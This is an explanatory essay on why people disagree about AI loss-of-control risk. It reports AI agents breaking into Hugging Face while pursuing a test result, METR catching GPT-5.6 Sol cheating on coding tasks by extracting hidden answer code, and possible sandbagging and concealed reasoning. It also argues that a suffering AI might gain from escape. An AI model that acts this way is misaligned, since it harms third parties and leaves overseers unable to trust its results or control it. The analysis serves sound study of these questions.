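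The COMPAS dispute had two sides because courts and defendants wanted different things from the tool. OpenAI did not defend the break-in, which harmed Hugging Face, and moved to contain the agents. Axios reported in August that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, cited the break-in as a sign that the danger was no longer speculative and argued that "no nation can survive an uncontrollable superintelligence".

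The incident is good evidence that agents can act against the wishes of everyone responsible for them. It is weaker evidence of the lasting takeover that many researchers fear, because OpenAI could still intervene and the agents seem to have been pursuing a test result.

Hugging Face investigated the attack with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful, according to NDTV. Chinese developers argue that such open models help defenders. Other experts worry that people can modify and redistribute them with little oversight. Both sides want to stop attacks like this one, but they disagree about whether open or restricted models make such attacks more likely to succeed.

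### Are the disagreements about facts or values?

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to measure what separates optimists from pessimists about AI. They used language models to break guests' arguments into premises across 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which has hosted many prominent AI researchers and executives. A premise could be a definition, a claim about present facts, a forecast, a causal claim, or a judgment about what is desirable.

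The models then compared 9,182 pairs of arguments, each with one optimistic and one pessimistic argument about whether AI threatens human existence. In 82% of the pairs, no one could consistently hold both conclusions. For these pairs, the models looked for the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the others were settled. If people disagreed about every kind of premise equally often, the two columns below would match.

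| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluation | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The remaining 4% or so concerned definitions. One pair was Yann LeCun, who thinks the risks are overstated and manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control is impossible. Both treated human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI will become powerful gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. By contrast, about a third of the disagreements about AI companions concerned values, such as whether a relationship with a machine can be as good as one with a person, though the sample was small.

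This supports the view that the dispute over loss of control is mostly factual. The obvious weakness is that people often leave their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues tried to allow for this by having the models infer missing premises, and more than 40% of the evaluations in their data were unstated. They also cite a project in which opposing experts argued for months and reached a similar diagnosis. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 arguments the models extracted. However, the guests of one podcast are a narrow group, and its conversations tend to focus on science and technology.

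The study also looked at why people expect different outcomes. Guests who agreed on the chance of disaster could still disagree about whether to accept it in return for cheaper medicine. Comparing optimists with pessimists would not reveal that disagreement.

### People who welcome a successor

Some people don't object to AI replacing humanity if it is the right kind of AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children" in 1988. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in 2017 that if people could create artificial beings with much better lives than their own, they would have a strong moral reason to let those beings take their place. Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, said in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not resist it.

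Shiller's argument is less of an exception than it seems, because it assumes that designers could choose their successors' traits, which would require them to solve Christiano's problem first. A machine that felt nothing and made paperclips would not have a better life than the people it replaced. Sutton is a real exception because he objects to the aim of keeping more intelligent beings under human control. A forecast would not settle his dispute with someone who values the survival of the human species for its own sake.

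The claim that no group gains from an escape also assumes that AI systems are not a group whose interests count. If some future system could suffer, keeping it under permanent control might wrong it, and it would gain from escaping. Whether any system has such interests is partly a factual question that nobody yet knows how to answer, and how much weight to give them would be a question of values. Jha and colleagues mention a related criticism that people who treat alignment as something to impose on AI may lose the chance to learn from it.

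These views are uncommon, so Jha and colleagues may still be right that almost nobody wants a takeover. But they presented the issue as clearly a question of fact, which it isn't for this minority.

### Whose control?

Christiano's definition refers to an operator, H. He thought "what H wants" was even harder to make precise than "trying", and that clarifying it was part of the alignment problem. If H is a group, it may not want any one thing. Among the three groups who answered the airport question, majority preferences formed a circle, so every answer lost to another.

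An agent can also escape one overseer's control by serving another. Suppose the port's owners tell the agent to record breaks that the dockers never took, and the agent reports this to the inspector. The owners will say they have lost control of it, while the dockers may think it behaved well. A rule that agents must never bypass their operator would prevent some dangerous behaviour, but it would also protect dishonest owners. People who want to keep AI under human control can disagree about this rule.

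The same problem exists on a larger scale. If a government's AI systems obeyed its every order, it would still control them, but its citizens might have lost the power to remove it from office. China's state-run *Global Times* applied a similar argument to countries, saying that Anthropic's proposals to slow down AI would shut China out of governing the technology and uphold American "monopolistic hegemony". That accusation may be unfair to Anthropic, but it is reasonable to ask who should control AI, and people can care a great deal about the answer even if they agree that somebody should.

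Control also depends on what an agent is authorised to do, which people rarely spell out. The port's manager might tell the agent to get a ship unloaded by Friday. If the agent finds a supervisor's password in a shared file and uses it to raise the cranes' speed limit, most people will say that it exceeded its instructions, even though nobody had forbidden this. The manager will find it harder to argue that the agent exceeded its instructions if he once praised a foreman for doing the same.

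### How METR scored cheating

Testers have to decide which behaviour is allowed before they can score an agent. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need, that a model completes half the time. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and about a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

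METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that a task disallows. It caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
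|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

An invented example shows how the rule affects a result. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task that takes people 20 hours. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly four times and cheats three times. Its success rate is 30% (3 of 10) if cheating counts as failure, 43% (3 of 7) if the tester leaves out the cheating, and 60% (6 of 10) if cheating counts as success. The model completes the task more than half the time only if cheating counts as success. In METR's test, leaving out the cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

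The right rule depends mainly on what testers want to measure. An employer who wants to know how much programming the model can do should count cheating as failure, because a model that copies the answer hasn't written the program. Someone worried about loss of control also wants to know how well the model can get around restrictions, and its cheating is evidence of that skill. Counting it as success on the original task would still be misleading, since the model would get credit for 20 hours of work it never did. It would be better to measure separately how often and how skilfully the model cheats. Once testers know what they want to measure, they can usually defend one rule on technical grounds.

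Value judgments come in when an official uses the figure to make a decision. If a regulator required stricter safeguards for models with a horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual rule but not under either of the others. A regulator that thinks releasing a dangerous model is much worse than delaying a safe one has a reason to prefer the higher estimates when it is unsure. The radiation regulators faced the same problem, which is called inductive risk.

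METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement and instead relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. It also suggested that the exact wording of tasks and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Some cheating may therefore reflect unclear rules about what the model was allowed to do.

The test also differs from a fairness audit, where a smaller gap between groups is usually good news. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggested OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It wrote that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR said only access to a company's internal systems could rule that out, and it warned the public not to rely on its evaluation as formal oversight.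 OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR said the review had not changed its conclusions.

### How much risk to accept

Agreement that an outcome is terrible doesn't determine what people should give up to make it less likely. Everybody objects to plane crashes, but regulators still allow flying. They set a *risk threshold*, a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from other industries. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. British regulators consider a nuclear plant unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if the risk is below 1 in a million.

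Sixteen AI companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to define the level at which severe risks would become intolerable. Most companies that have set limits use *capability thresholds*, which describe what a model can do, such as helping someone acquire a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle because they concern the harm itself. But nobody can yet estimate the risks from advanced AI reliably, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low estimate. They therefore recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds for now, and using risk thresholds to help set them.

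How strict a risk threshold is for AI depends on what it counts. If AI had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone, each person would face the highest risk that British regulators tolerate from a nuclear plant. But a nuclear accident would kill only some of the people exposed, whereas the expected number of deaths from AI would be 8 billion ÷ 10,000, or 800,000 a year. Risk analysts distinguish *individual risk*, the yearly chance that a particular person dies, from *societal risk*, which concerns the probability of events that kill many people at once. A limit on individual risk would treat the power plant and AI alike, while a limit on societal risk would be much stricter for AI. Neither measure counts the people who would never be born, and Koessler and colleagues list the value of future generations among the questions that somebody has to answer.

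Even so, estimates of the risk differ so much that people may disagree about policy whichever threshold they adopt. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). That is roughly 1% a year, a hundred times the British limit for nuclear plants. If the real chance were one in a trillion a year, the expected toll would be less than one death per century. Hubinger's figure would exceed every threshold mentioned above, while the lower one would fall below any that people are likely to propose.

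Values matter more for estimates in between, or when officials have to act without a reliable estimate. Koessler and colleagues identify three trade-offs: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on reducing risk, and how cautious to be when these are uncertain. A patient dying of a disease that AI might help to cure could reasonably accept a risk that a healthy 20-year-old would refuse, although both want to avoid loss of control. Somebody has to choose the threshold on behalf of everyone, as with the Census Bureau's epsilon.

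Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to choose the acceptable level of risk, but want companies to start experimenting now, since companies already accept some risk whenever they release a model. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have taken over a decision that belongs to democratic deliberation. They cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer and pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who held that in a democracy a technologist's job ends with measuring risks.

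Khlaaf and Myers West also object that the companies' promises are too vague to test. A developer may promise that its models will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", for example, without defining a catastrophe or giving a probability. They argue that engineers can establish safety only for a particular use, just as aviation authorities certify a particular design of aircraft rather than vehicles in general. If so, a single threshold for a general-purpose model makes little sense. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to regulate chatbots the way nuclear reactors are regulated, but it applies less to an agent's ability to evade its overseers, which could be dangerous whatever the agent is used for.

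The list of risks that need thresholds also depends on whom the drafters consult. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, first concentrated on capabilities that malicious people could misuse. They added large-scale discrimination and economic disruption in response to policy developments and workshops with outside experts. Their final list includes both loss of human oversight and discrimination, so a regulator with a limited budget would have to decide which to work on first. They recommend a margin of safety because estimates are uncertain, but its size is another choice between caution and cost.

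### Competing priorities

People who oppose an AI takeover can still disagree about ordinary engineering decisions. Jha and colleagues give the example of chatbots that invent facts. Researchers concerned about misinformation want to reduce these errors, but those concerned about takeover may object that a more accurate system also understands its own situation better, which could help it notice when it is being tested and do badly on purpose.

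Another example concerns the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. A developer could train a model to keep offensive or alarming passages out of this reasoning, which users might appreciate. Jha and colleagues warn that this may teach the model to hide its intentions, and METR praised OpenAI for refraining from such training. Developers would have to choose between a small benefit to users today and a better chance of catching deception later. The choice would be easier if they knew how often the training leads to concealment, but they would still have to decide how much annoyance or offence to accept. Because of such conflicts, Jha and colleagues ask researchers to state what they are aligning and to what.

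### Does the warning serve developers?

Several critics think that talk of losing control benefits the companies that build AI. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* cites Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's argument that presenting "misaligned" AI as a danger to human survival helps developers evade accountability. The paper adds that accidents result from design decisions, such as what data to use and how to release a model, rather than from mysterious behaviour that emerges by itself. The break-in at Hugging Face illustrates the concern. Saying that "the agents escaped" instead of "OpenAI ran a dangerous test in an insecure environment" shifts responsibility from the company to the machines.

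A second accusation is that the warnings help established companies keep out competitors. Chinese state media made it in September 2026. Chatham House, a British think tank, took it seriously in *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026), which advised governments to heed Anthropic's warning but not to let it become a pretext for entrenching American companies.

The motives of the people who give a warning don't show whether it is true. Many who fear loss of control have no stake in the leading companies' success, including Yao in Beijing and the editors of *Qiushi*. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before warning publicly that AI could kill humanity by the end of the decade. People can also believe that systems might escape control without excusing their makers. After the first joint meeting of Chinese and Western scientists, Bengio called on developers to demonstrate that their approach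 was safe before training and deploying a system. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on developers who can't: "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop."

Whether the warning helps developers therefore depends on the policy that follows from it. Requiring proof of safety before training would burden the leading companies most, because they train the most capable systems. Limiting advanced AI to a few licensed companies would protect the leading companies' position. A government that fears losing control of AI could adopt either policy, and its choice will depend partly on how much power it is willing to leave with those companies.
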